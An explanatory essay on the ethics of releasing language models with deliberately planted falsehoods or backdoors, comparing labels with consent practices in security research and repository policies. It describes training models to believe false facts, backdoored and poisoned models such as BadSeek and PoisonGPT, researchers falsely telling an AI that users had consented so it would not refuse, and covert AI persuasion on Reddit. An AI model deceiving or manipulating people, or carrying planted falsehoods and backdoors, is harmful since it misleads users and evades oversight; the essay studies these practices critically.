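If a user pastes in a document that begins "everything here is false" and asks a model for a summary, the warning and the claims are both part of the input. The model's attention mechanism can carry information from one to the other, so the warning can affect every word of the reply. Neither the warning nor the claims change the model's weights, which stay fixed during use.

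Training does change the weights. The model goes through the document, predicting each token from those before it, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. It makes this adjustment for the false sentences as well as the true ones. With a labelled document, it raises

P(false claim | warning, earlier text)

which is the probability of the false claim given that the warning came before it. A student who later asks the model about paracetamol types no warning, so her answer depends on a different quantity:

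P(false claim | her question)

A label offers protection only if the model learns that texts with the notice make a certain claim, without learning the claim itself. Both lessons predict the training text equally well, and nothing in the training procedure favours the more careful one. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that models mostly learn the claim, unless it conflicts with a great deal that they already know or the text gives them a role to attach it to.

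Warnings affect people quite differently. A reader who forgets a warning has at least understood it once, and in Ecker and colleagues' experiment that understanding helped somewhat. Llama could understand the disclaimers when someone asked about them, but no one asks a model questions during training.

The difference also favours the label when builders leave the choice of a model to an AI agent, as they increasingly do. The agent can open the model's page and read the card as part of its input. Llama spotted the disclaimers, which suggests that such an agent could recognise a full label, perhaps more reliably than a person in a hurry. However, Slocum and colleagues asked Llama outright whether the documents were trustworthy, and an agent told only to find a small model for a pharmacy study aid would not be asked that question.

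### Labelled falsehoods left online

Researchers who deliberately modify models often publish the false text they trained them on, and companies may later collect that text from the web as training data. As a precaution, researchers usually label the text. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals and bushfire rumours. They also invented a claim about a real place, and they write that they mark that claim as fabricated wherever the materials appear.

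That is good practice for the sake of human readers. It probably does less for a model that trains on the material, and how much less depends on the claim. Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers had some effect when a claim contradicted basic knowledge, as "The capital of France is Berlin" does, but almost none when the claim was plausible, as an invented story about a real place would be.

The amount of text matters too. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically began to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, and the least plausible facts needed the most. PS4CoT's pharmacology model roughly fits this pattern. It learned from about 300 documents per fact, if its makers divided them evenly, and it picked the planted answers only a little more often than the original model did. By the same standard, two blog posts and two preprints are far too few to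 have taught a chatbot about bixonimania, which is another reason to think Copilot found the disease by searching. An invented word might need less text than an ordinary falsehood, since no other page contradicts it, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test that.

One of Slocum and colleagues' full datasets has 40,000 documents on a single false fact, several times the number at which belief usually appeared. But a company that happened to collect such a set would mix it with trillions of tokens of other text, while Slocum and colleagues added only one ordinary web page for each false document. They also trained a finished chat model, whereas a company usually adds web text early and trains the model a good deal more afterwards. Either difference could weaken the planted belief, so their experiment is not a forecast of what one stray dataset would do to a commercial model.

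Making models larger seems unlikely, by itself, to stop them believing falsehoods that are labelled as such. Across several model families, with between one billion and 72 billion weights, belief in the planted facts was at least as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, absorbed the false facts especially well. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers could train newer ones to treat such labels differently.

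A researcher can make the label somewhat more useful by repeating it inside every document, because a program can leave behind a single notice in the dataset's README as easily as it can a model card. Judging by the only test that prevented belief altogether, it would help more to store the false text as conversations that begin with an instruction to pretend. But other researchers may need the plain documents to repeat the experiment, and a program that strips out the instruction would leave an ordinary falsehood.

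The falsehood researchers choose probably matters more than how they word the notice. Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers helped only with claims that the model already had strong reasons to reject, and most people would reject those too. A false claim that doubles the safe dose of paracetamol is an attractive test for an auditing tool because the wrong number looks ordinary. For the same reason, a disclaimer is unlikely to stop another model from learning the claim.

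## How a warning differs from consent in security research

A researcher who labels a modified model has already decided what to plant in it and where to publish it, and uses the label to inform other people of that decision. But a researcher who wants to test a company's computer security normally has to ask the company first, and the company can refuse.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its pharmacists would notice a chatbot that recommends double the safe dose of paracetamol. The head of pharmacy agrees to a two-week trial, limited to paracetamol, on a training system that no patient depends on. She could have refused the trial, and she can end it with a phone call. A full label on a public model discloses the same false dose but doesn't limit where the model is used. A student whose study aid runs on that model never had a chance to refuse it and can't call it off.

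A builder who reads a full label learns about the false dose before she downloads the file, and she can leave the file alone or delete it later. If she goes ahead, she has more or less agreed to the risk to herself, but she can't agree on behalf of her users, who are the people likely to get hurt.

### Penetration tests and staff phishing exercises

In a penetration test, a company hires people to break into its own systems and report how they did it. Before the work starts, the company signs an authorisation that names the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use and the dates of the test. It also lists what they must leave alone, such as life-support machines in a hospital. Each side gives the other a contact who is available at any hour. They also agree when the testers must stop, for example if a system becomes unstable or the testers find signs of a real intruder. Without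 the authorisation, the same break-in would be a crime in most countries.

The person who signs must also have the authority to do so. In September 2019 police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside the county courthouse at night. The testers had a letter showing that the state's court administration had hired them, but the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

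In a phishing exercise, a company tests its staff by sending them a fake email, such as a request to reset a password, and counting how many click the link. The staff don't know that the email is a test, so they haven't individually consented to it. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader cited such exercises as proof that security testing is often done without its subjects' consent. Another replied that someone senior will have approved the exercise, and that employees have probably accepted terms of use that allow such monitoring.

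The reply is mostly right, because the employer owns the email system, suffers the loss if a real attack succeeds, and can stop the exercise if it goes badly. Staff may also know from their terms of use that tests happen, though not when. But the employer's authority covers only its own business, so it can't agree to a stranger reading its accountants' private messages, even though it can agree to a test that takes up a few minutes of their working day.

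In security research, a "white hat" hacker works with permission, while a "gray hat" breaks into systems without permission but intends to improve their security. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, argue that much research on attacking language models resembles gray-hat work. Most of these researchers have no mandate from any organisation and don't answer directly to the people whom an attack would affect.

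The comparison fits less well when people modify a model on their own computers. They have not broken into anything, because the original developer released the weights for others to change. They need permission once their experiment involves other people's systems or reactions.

### The Menlo Report and people whom nobody can ask

A company's managers can sign a consent form, but some studies affect thousands of people whom the researcher can't identify. *The Menlo Report* (2012), written by a working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, addresses this problem. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, the American guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research, for studies of computers and networks.

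The group kept all three of Belmont's principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part. In computer research it also covers people who are affected by the study but are not its subjects. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing likely benefits against likely harms. Justice means sharing the burdens fairly, so a researcher shouldn't target people because they are easy to reach. The group added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which requires researchers to check the relevant laws, explain their methods openly and answer for what they do.

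The group divides informed consent into notice, comprehension and voluntariness. A label gives notice, and people who read it may understand it if it is clearly written. The group wants consent forms to suit a reader of about 13 or 14, a standard that few model cards would meet. Consent is voluntary only if the person can say no and can later withdraw without penalty. It covers only the purpose the person agreed to and doesn't bind other members of their organisation.

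The working group accepts that researchers sometimes cannot ask. A study of internet traffic may involve millions of users, and a study of a botnet (a network of computers that criminals have taken over) may involve hundreds of thousands of owners who don't know that their machines are infected. Under American rules for federally funded research, an ethics board can then waive consent if:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
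2. the waiver won't harm their rights and welfare;
3. the researcher could not practicably do the work without the waiver;
4. the subjects will get further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A public model that doubles the dose of paracetamol would fail several of these conditions, even with a full label. The risk to the pharmacy student is more than minimal. The researcher can test an auditing tool without involving her, so he doesn't need a waiver. He also can't inform her afterwards, because he doesn't know who she is. A model that gives a false opening date for a bridge would easily meet the first two conditions but would still have trouble meeting the last two.

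Under the American rules, the student probably isn't a subject of the research, because the researcher collects no data about her, and so no ethics board would need to see his project. But the working group thought researchers should ask whether their work could harm people, not only whether it has human subjects. Its examples were software that controls medical devices and factories, where an experiment on a machine can injure someone who has never heard of the experiment.

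When a researcher can't reach the users, the group suggests that a network or platform owner may sometimes consent on their behalf, because it already has a contract with them. The group is cautious about this because some providers will understand the request better than others, and a researcher might study only the customers of whichever company agreed. It also expects boards to require that researchers tell people afterwards and let them have their data destroyed. It allows an exception for some phishing studies, where people might be hurt more by learning that a researcher had tricked them than by the trick itself.

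### Package names that people mistype

Python programmers install add-on packages from PyPI, a public repository that works much like Hugging Face does for models. Anyone can upload a package, and programmers install it by typing its name. Tschacher (2016) uploaded packages under names that people type by mistake, such as "reqeusts" for "requests", and described the results in *typosquatting package managers*.

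For his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded 214 packages over several months to PyPI and two similar repositories for Ruby and JavaScript. Each contained a small program that ran during installation and reported to a university server. Computers at 17,289 internet addresses ran it, some of them on US government and military networks. At least 43.6% ran it with administrator rights, which would have let a real attacker take over the whole machine.

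The program also printed a warning that the user might have mistyped the name, with a link to a page about the research. It printed this only after it had run and sent its report, so users could not read the warning until the experiment on them was over.

Tschacher called the information he collected non-personal. But on Linux and Mac computers, the program also copied lines from the user's command history that showed which Python packages she had tried to install. He received such histories from 1,454 machines and searched them for more mistyped names. According to *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016), he used some of these names in the second phase of the experiment. The people who ran PyPI and other repositories were in contact with him during the study. They asked for some changes, including that he stop copying command histories, but were otherwise fairly tolerant.

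That tolerance is a weak kind of consent, because it came after the study had begun and from the repositories, not from the people whose machines ran the program. Still, the repositories, unlike his subjects, could have made Tschacher stop. Edge wondered what might have happened to him in the United States, where prosecutors have sometimes used computer crime laws against researchers. Safe harbours are meant to reduce that risk.

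Attackers also used the technique he demonstrated. In September 2017 Slovakia's National Security Authority reported 11 malicious packages, with names such as "urlib3" and "setup-tools", that had been on PyPI for about three months. The administrators removed them within 70 minutes of Python's security team receiving the report. That month Benjamin Bach and Hanno Böck began registering names themselves to keep attackers from using them. Their packages also contacted a server so that the pair could count installations. Python's security team reported that they had blocked about 7,500 attempted installations between 13 and 16 September.

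This figure covers attempts to install modules from Python's standard library, though people sometimes treat it as a count of spelling mistakes. These modules come with the language and don't need to be installed. The blocked attempts made up about 0.006% of PyPI's roughly 123 million downloads over the same days.

Bach and Böck didn't ask users for consent either, but their project is easier to defend than Tschacher's because anyone who tried to install one of their packages was safer than if a criminal had registered the name first. PyPI's administrators soon blocked everyone from registering standard library names. That protected all users without experimenting on any of them, although Tschacher's figures had helped to show why it was worth doing.

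### The hypocrite commits

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing. People all over the world submit small changes to its code, called patches, and experienced developers called maintainers review them. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would notice a patch that fixed one bug while creating a worse one. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

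Wu and Lu (2020) describe in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* how they searched the kernel for places that were one step away from a security hole, such as code that freed a piece of memory and would become dangerous if something later used that memory again. They found three such places, each connected to a real but minor bug. For each bug they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that appeared to fix it but supplied the missing step. They emailed these patches to the Linux community from an account that didn't identify them. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw, asked him not to use the patch, and sent a correct one.

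According to Wu and Lu, none of the flawed patches reached the kernel. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four patches from that month, one of them valid, and also reports that all four were stopped at review. So the experiment had a stopping rule that worked, but only the experimenters knew about it. A penetration tester's client would not accept a test she could not end herself.

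Wu and Lu didn't consult their university's ethics board beforehand, because they thought they were studying a process and not people. They went to the board after critics objected to the paper's abstract, and it decided that the work was not human research. That decision is surprising, because the federal definition quoted in *The Menlo Report* says a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction. Wu and Lu collected no personal details, but the process they studied consisted of people reading their emails and deciding whether to approve a patch, and they recorded those decisions.

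The University of Minnesota researchers who sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux maintainers admitted that they had wasted the maintainers' time, and wrote that they hadn't been able to think of a better way. They also suggested that open-source projects add a line to their rules that their own experiment would have broken: "By submitting the patch, I agree to not intend to introduce bugs."

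Eight months later, on 6 April 2021, the same group sent five more patches from a different project. The university says these were sincere, though unnecessary and of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), dated 21 April, announced that the department had suspended this line of research.

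Linux developers then reviewed 435 earlier contributions linked to the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. The rest had already been fixed, no longer mattered or fell outside the inquiry for some other reason. The flawed patches themselves had taken up a little of a few people's time. Most of the damage came from lost trust, because developers could no longer assume that a bad patch from Minnesota was an honest mistake.

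Wu, Lu and their colleague Aditya Pakki apologised in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), and withdrew the paper. They wrote that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have been looking for the patches. In Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim vice-president for research, agreed that they should have asked. But he thought the researchers' own department should supervise computer science, rather than an ethics board.

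Some of the criticism was overblown. One commenter on LWN invoked the Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors, and another reasonably complained that this trivialised the code. A researcher who had helped raise the original complaint answered that even wasted time is a harm if people haven't agreed to it. A small harm may be a good reason for an ethics board to approve a study quickly, but it doesn't mean the subjects have consented.

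Under the Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines*, anyone may study the code and the public mailing lists. Developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones, and researchers need each developer's explicit agreement before experimenting on them. This is stricter than the rule for a phishing exercise, probably because many kernel developers are volunteers or work for different companies, so no single employer could agree for them all.

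### AI comments on Reddit

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich used the forum, which then had 3.8 million members, to test how persuasive AI-written arguments are. They posted more than 1,700 comments there between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* and The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Their accounts posed as ordinary members, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

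A second AI read the posting histories of the people the accounts were replying to and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the arguments could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions this AI received. The researchers told it that "The users participating in this study have provided informed consent" and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented. The researchers had thought about consent, and presumably made the false claim because the AI might otherwise have refused.

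The forum's rules already banned AI-generated comments. The researchers acknowledged this when they told the moderators about the study after it had ended. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible" and that its importance to society justified breaking the rules. They also said they had read every comment before posting it, to make sure it was harmless.

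The rule makes the Zurich case worse than Minnesota's. Linux had no written policy on deceptive research in 2020, so Wu and Lu could at least tell themselves that the question was open. The moderators in the Zurich case had ruled out such research in advance.

Swissinfo reports that the project went to an ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, the only one involving AI bots. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the researchers ignored at least the part about the rules.

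The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, apologised to the forum's users. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

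### Whether asking would spoil the test

The Minnesota and Zurich researchers gave the same defence. They argued that asking for permission makes it impossible to measure how people behave when they suspect nothing, so researchers have to go ahead without asking if the question matters enough.

The factual part of this defence is sound. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment from July 2026 in which people were less persuaded by a chatbot when they knew it was trying to persuade them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that the setting also matters a great deal. He assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against a participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage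 point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved them by 21 points. A researcher who tested only the open version would badly misjudge the effect of the hidden one.

But this shows only that the subjects can't know the details in advance. The researcher can still ask somebody else for consent, tell the subjects something more general, or explain everything after the test.

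A phishing exercise relies on consent from someone other than the people being tested. Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior Linux developers to approve the plan, watch the patches and keep quiet. The Zurich team could have asked the forum's moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask first. The moderators might well have refused to let bots pose as rape victims, but that is a poor reason for not asking. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without posting anything to its members.

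Agreement from people in charge doesn't always satisfy the people they speak for. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) describes a study of open-source projects, the largest of which had more than 1,200 contributors. The researchers couldn't ask every contributor, so they asked each project to put a notice in its README file saying it was being studied. Some projects thought a README was the wrong place, and they and the researchers agreed to use a public discussion page and a message to the project's mailing list instead. Some people disliked being asked at all. The notice still gave contributors a chance to object, which the maintainers in the Minnesota study never had.

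Researchers can also ask subjects to accept a deception without telling them what it is. Franklin Miller, David Wendler and Leora Swartzman proposed this in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005) and called it authorised deception. Patients in placebo studies often have to believe something untrue about their treatment. The three argued that researchers should tell people before they enrol that the description of the study is deliberately inaccurate in some respect, and promise to explain the inaccuracy at the end. Anyone who objects can decline to enrol.

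Advance consent would have suited Linux quite well. Maintainers could have agreed that a few of the patches they received over the next year might be deliberately flawed. They would probably have been more alert for the first few weeks, so the results would have overstated how well they normally catch flaws. But if flawed patches had got past reviewers who knew that some were coming, that would have been stronger evidence of a problem than the original experiment produced.

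In the American TrojAI programme, teams building detectors for sabotaged models knew that some of the models they received had hidden triggers, but not which ones. Nobody had deceived them about the contest, and it still tested their detectors.

A commenter on Retraction Watch applied a related idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok to Reddit. A government can't publish its war plans, but citizens can agree that war plans should be secret. Similarly, the researchers could have asked the forum's members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. The commenter expected most to say no, and suggested that the researchers could then have set up their own forum with rules that allowed such posts.

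Persuasion researchers can also recruit people who know they are in a study. Participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gave informed consent beforehand, and at the end the researchers explained the experiment's different versions and repeated that they had told the chatbot to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran experiments with 6,923 people and found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, which is close to what the Zurich team wanted to learn. Neither study can show how AI-written arguments would work on a forum where people aren't expecting an experiment. The Zurich design could test that, but it involved deceiving strangers about a rape, and whether the findings were worth that is a separate question.

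Debriefing means explaining everything to participants afterwards. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study with a thorough debriefing. Participants agreed to talk to a chatbot that imitated a person, but didn't know it was following particular conversational strategies. At the end, the researchers revealed the strategies in stages during an interview, explained why they had hidden them, and let participants withdraw their data or keep a copy.

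Debriefing can't undo everything, because people may go on relying on a falsehood after it is corrected, as in the minibus experiment. A debriefing about a false dose should therefore include the correct one. Debriefing also requires the researcher to know who was deceived. The Zurich team could have written to everyone its accounts had answered, but a researcher whose model has spread through copies and study aids wouldn't know whom to write to.

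The table compares these arrangements with a labelled public model.

| Case | Who is told | When | Can they refuse? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The client's managers | Before, in writing | Yes | The client |
| Staff phishing exercise | Managers, then staff | Managers before, staff usually after | Managers can, staff can't | Managers |
| Tschacher's packages, 2016 | The person installing | After the program has run | No | Tschacher or the repository |
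| Bach and Böck's packages, 2017 | The person installing | When the installation is blocked | No | Bach, Böck or PyPI |
| Hypocrite commits, 2020 | The reviewing maintainer, about the flaw only | After approving the patch | No | The researchers |
| Reddit comments, 2024–25 | The moderators, then the members | After the experiment | No | The researchers |
| Authorised deception | Every participant | Before, with the details afterwards | Yes | Each participant, by leaving |
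| Labelled model: builder who reads the full label | The builder | Before she downloads it | Yes | The builder, for her own copy |
| Labelled model: end user | Nobody, unless the builder tells her | Perhaps never | No | The builder |

### Which releases need consent

Most releases of modified models are publications, not experiments on people. Suppose a researcher uploads a fully labelled model organism under his own name, and the model states a harmless falsehood, such as a wrong date for a bridge. He isn't studying the people who download it, so he needs to inform them but doesn't need their consent. Requiring consent from every possible user would end this kind of publishing and protect hardly anyone, because the falsehood wouldn't injure them.

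A release becomes an experiment on people when the researcher wants to learn from their reactions. If he uploads a model without a label, or under a name that imitates someone else's, to see who falls for it, the downloaders are his subjects, as Tschacher's were. He should have the agreement of the repository and of the organisation whose name he is borrowing. Mithril Security didn't even tell Hugging Face about PoisonGPT beforehand. Such agreement would cover the use of the site and the name, but it wouldn't be consent from the people who might rely on the model. To get consent from users, he could recruit builders who agree to an unspecified deception, give them a choice of models in a closed copy of the repository, and tell them afterwards which one he had altered. A partial label wouldn't replace any of this, because he is studying the people who miss it.

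A researcher also needs consent to test the model in someone else's workplace, as in the hospital trial. The head of pharmacy can agree to a test on a training system but not on the live system, because patients would bear the risk and she can't consent for them.

The remaining case is a public model with a falsehood that could hurt someone, such as the double dose of paracetamol. A full label is enough for the builder who reads it, since she can refuse to use the model. The student doesn't have that choice, and nobody else can accept the risk for her. Hugging Face can agree to host the file and the builder can agree to run it, but they have no more authority over the student's health than the state of Iowa had over the county courthouse. Since the researcher can't get the student's consent and can't count on his warning reaching her, he should plant a harmless falsehood instead or keep the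 weights off the open site.

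## What repositories require, and what can be done beyond a label

A researcher who wants to put modified weights on an open site must also follow the site's rules. Repositories differ in how much a label counts, and at the strictest one a research label makes no difference.

### What Hugging Face bans

Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), uploads "must not be misleading or unlawful", and the company may remove them at its discretion. A separate content policy bans "intentionally deceptive Content", such as disinformation and scams, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, dates the policy to 10 April 2025 in *Hugging Face Content Policy* and had recorded no changes to it by 21 October 2026.

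How these rules apply to a labelled model depends on whether "content" means the whole page or only the weights. If it means the whole page, a model that gives a false paracetamol dose doesn't mislead anyone who has read a model card disclosing the error. If it means only the weights, they are misleading by design, and Hugging Face would have to delete every model organism with a planted falsehood. The company evidently doesn't read its rules that way, since it hosts whole collections of such models. PoisonGPT was in a worse position because its account name was misleading regardless of the weights.

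ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces another clause, which prohibits content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". Read literally, this covers BadSeek even if it is honestly labelled, because the model writes backdoored code. The clause has no exception for research, so people who publish such models depend on Hugging Face's judgement.

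Hugging Face revised its content policy a few weeks before PoisonGPT appeared. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value and applied it to what users see on the site and how other people portray them. A student who gets a wrong dose from a study aid fits neither description very well. But ConductAtlas records that the policy also lets the company act on content outside its listed categories, again with consent as "a core value", so Hugging Face could read the policy broadly enough to cover her.

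Hugging Face can penalize a model's owner without deleting the model. When users flag a model as high-risk, the company considers showing it less prominently, asking the owner to restrict access or make it private, and disabling access, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. It can also suspend or close the owner's account, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*.

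### How a gate works

Restricting access usually means gating, which a model's owner can turn on without waiting for a complaint. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, anyone who wants the files must then agree to share their username and email address with the owner. By default, they get access as soon as they agree, but the owner can choose to approve each person manually. The owner can also add questions, checkboxes and a custom message. In Hugging Face's sample message, people promise not to use the model for experiments that harm human subjects.

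People can request access to a gated model only in a web browser. A script that fetches the model by name fails unless it includes the access token (a kind of password) of someone who has already agreed to the terms. A builder who copied the name from a colleague's script would get an error and have to visit the model's page, where the researcher can put "this model recommends double the safe dose of paracetamol" above the button for requesting access. She might click without reading, and if the colleague had left his token in the script, she would never see the page. Even so, a gate addresses the most common reason people miss a model card, which is that they never open it.

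The researcher also gets a list of the people he gave access to, with their email addresses. If he discovers another false answer, or hears that somebody has put the model into a study aid, he can email them all. He still can't contact the students who use the study aid, but without gated access he couldn't contact the people building with the model either.

A gate doesn't carry over to copies of the files, though. The owner can withdraw a user's access at any time, but the user keeps any copy she has already downloaded. Under the terms of service, the owner of a public model also gives every user permanent permission to copy and modify it through the site, and a copy on a new page has no gate unless the person who posted it adds one.

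Under the terms, nobody may remove a reference to a "reasonable and customary" licence from a copy, but an ordinary warning has no such protection. A researcher might therefore write the warning into the licence. This is worth trying, but a licence that includes a warning about paracetamol may not count as customary, and some derivatives drop their parent's licence anyway.

A small release called *Security Research PoC* combines an access gate with a label. Its maker built it for huntr, a programme that collects reports of vulnerabilities in model file formats. The file gets past security scanners and runs code as soon as someone loads it. The model card explains this, states that the code only writes a marker file in the current folder, and tells people to use the model only for security testing. Users must agree to share their contact details before downloading it, which makes an accidental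 download unlikely. The payload is harmless and fully described, so the maker has done about as much as one can ask. The card lacks only the structured fields at the top that programs read, so software that catalogues models would find no warning there.

### Sites for reading code and sites for installing it

GitHub owns npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages, but the two sites have different rules about dangerous research because people use them differently.

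The code-hosting site GitHub has explicitly allowed research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) since June 2021, and it assumes that people posting such research mean well, according to its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* recommends but does not require a disclaimer in the README or the code, and a contact address for complaints. GitHub still forbids using the site to carry out attacks. If criminals are making heavy use of a research project in a live attack, GitHub usually puts the project behind a login, and deletes it only as a last resort.

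npm asks for more. Its rule appeared in npm's *Dual-Use Content Policy* (2026), last updated on 28 July 2026, and covers packages such as penetration-testing tools, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The publisher has to declare such a package in two places:

1. a field called contentPolicy in the package's settings file, with the value "dual-use", which programs can read;
2. a text file called DISCLOSURE, which describes what the package can do and its legitimate purpose, and which npm's reviewers may read.

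The declaration must stay in every later version unless npm's staff agree to remove it. The publisher must also confirm each release with two-factor authentication, so someone who steals only a password can't quietly replace a labelled research tool with something more harmful.

npm explains that its packages typically install and run automatically, often because some other package needs them. A developer who installs one package may receive dozens of others that she has never heard of. Nobody reads the READMEs of all those packages, so a disclaimer there would protect almost no one. Somebody who finds an exploit on GitHub, by contrast, is normally looking at the page that carries the disclaimer.

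A declaration helps npm's staff judge a package, but it doesn't entitle anybody to publish. npm may still review the package, and it bans malware whatever the publisher has declared.

npm now scans every new package for malware before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Honest publishers have a good reason to declare their security tools, which can look like malware to a scanner and risk being blocked if undeclared. GitHub is introducing the declaration requirement gradually and emailing the maintainers it affects.

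npm is also making installation less automatic. Under GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a version planned for July 2026 no longer runs the scripts that packages supply for installation unless the developer allows them. This would have stopped the program in Tschacher's 2016 experiment, which ran during installation. But the rest of a package still runs when an application uses it, so npm's reason for requiring a declaration survives the change.

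PyPI, the Python repository, adapted its rules from GitHub's but reversed the part about research. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* bans malware and exploits even when they are for research, on the grounds that people use PyPI for installing and running code, "and not for research". It also bans code that hides what it does and names that are deceptively similar to other people's, and a researcher can't satisfy these rules by writing a better disclaimer.

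GitHub and PyPI are more lenient about false statements than about malware. GitHub's *Misinformation and Disinformation* policy prohibits medical claims that endanger health, but GitHub considers whether the content has "clear disclaimers". PyPI has the same passage. This distinction is sensible because a disclaimer can change what a reader believes about a false sentence, but does not change how malware runs.

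A model that gives a false dose falls between these cases. The harm comes from a false statement, which a disclaimer could correct, but software can fetch the model without showing anyone the disclaimer. People use Hugging Face both for browsing, like GitHub, and for installing, like npm. It recommends model cards, much as GitHub recommends disclaimers, but by npm's reasoning it should require a declaration, at least for models whose makers have planted something harmful in them.

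Such a rule would probably achieve less than npm's does, for two reasons. People don't often download a model without asking for it, as part of something else, so the gain would be smaller. The rule would also be harder to enforce. npm's scanner catches many undeclared tools, but the *AuditBench* results suggest that no scanner could reliably find an undeclared false dose. An uploader who wanted to deceive people would leave out the declaration and probably not be caught.

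The rule would still help with models from honest makers, who are the ones who label their models. Hugging Face could also improve on npm's version, which makes a declaration persist in later versions of the same package but not in a copy that somebody else publishes under another name. Many derivatives on Hugging Face have a machine-readable field that identifies their parent model, so the site could pass the declaration down to them automatically.

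### A research label that nobody could check

In January 2026, somebody uploaded a package called "researchpoc" to PyPI containing a note that described it as a research proof of concept. *Malicious code in researchpoc (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) catalogue of harmful packages, lists it as malicious.

Kamil Mańkowski, who reported the package, thought it was probably meant for "dependency confusion", an attack in which someone publishes a package under the same name as a company's private one, hoping that the company's software will install the public version. The version number, 99.99.9, fits his guess, because installation programs generally install the highest version they find. But the package's author had deliberately made the code unreadable, so Mańkowski could not tell whether the research claim was true. He grouped it with "questionable"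 penetration tests whose typical behaviour includes copying settings from the victim's machine.

He may have been unfair to a genuine researcher. If so, the researcher is mainly to blame, because he asked people to trust a label and made it impossible to check. PyPI has been more forgiving towards people who fix this problem. Its administrators began quarantining suspicious projects in August 2024 and had quarantined about 140 by the end of the year. PyPI (2024) reports that only one had been released from quarantine. It contained obfuscated code, which its owner corrected after the administrators contacted him.

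Model weights can't be checked by reading them, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. A programmer can read a short script and confirm that it only writes a marker file, but she can't confirm from eight billion numbers that the dose of paracetamol is the only thing wrong. She needs other evidence, such as the original model or the researcher's training documents. With a ROME edit like Mithril's, she could subtract the original weights from the edited ones and see that only one matrix had changed, but not which fact the change affected. With a model trained on invented documents, those documents are the best evidence, so a researcher who withholds them to prevent reuse also makes his label harder to trust.

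### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. He then used bots running the model to post more than 30,000 messages there, to people who hadn't agreed to an experiment. According to The Gradient, he afterwards released the trained model on Hugging Face and a model card, among other things.

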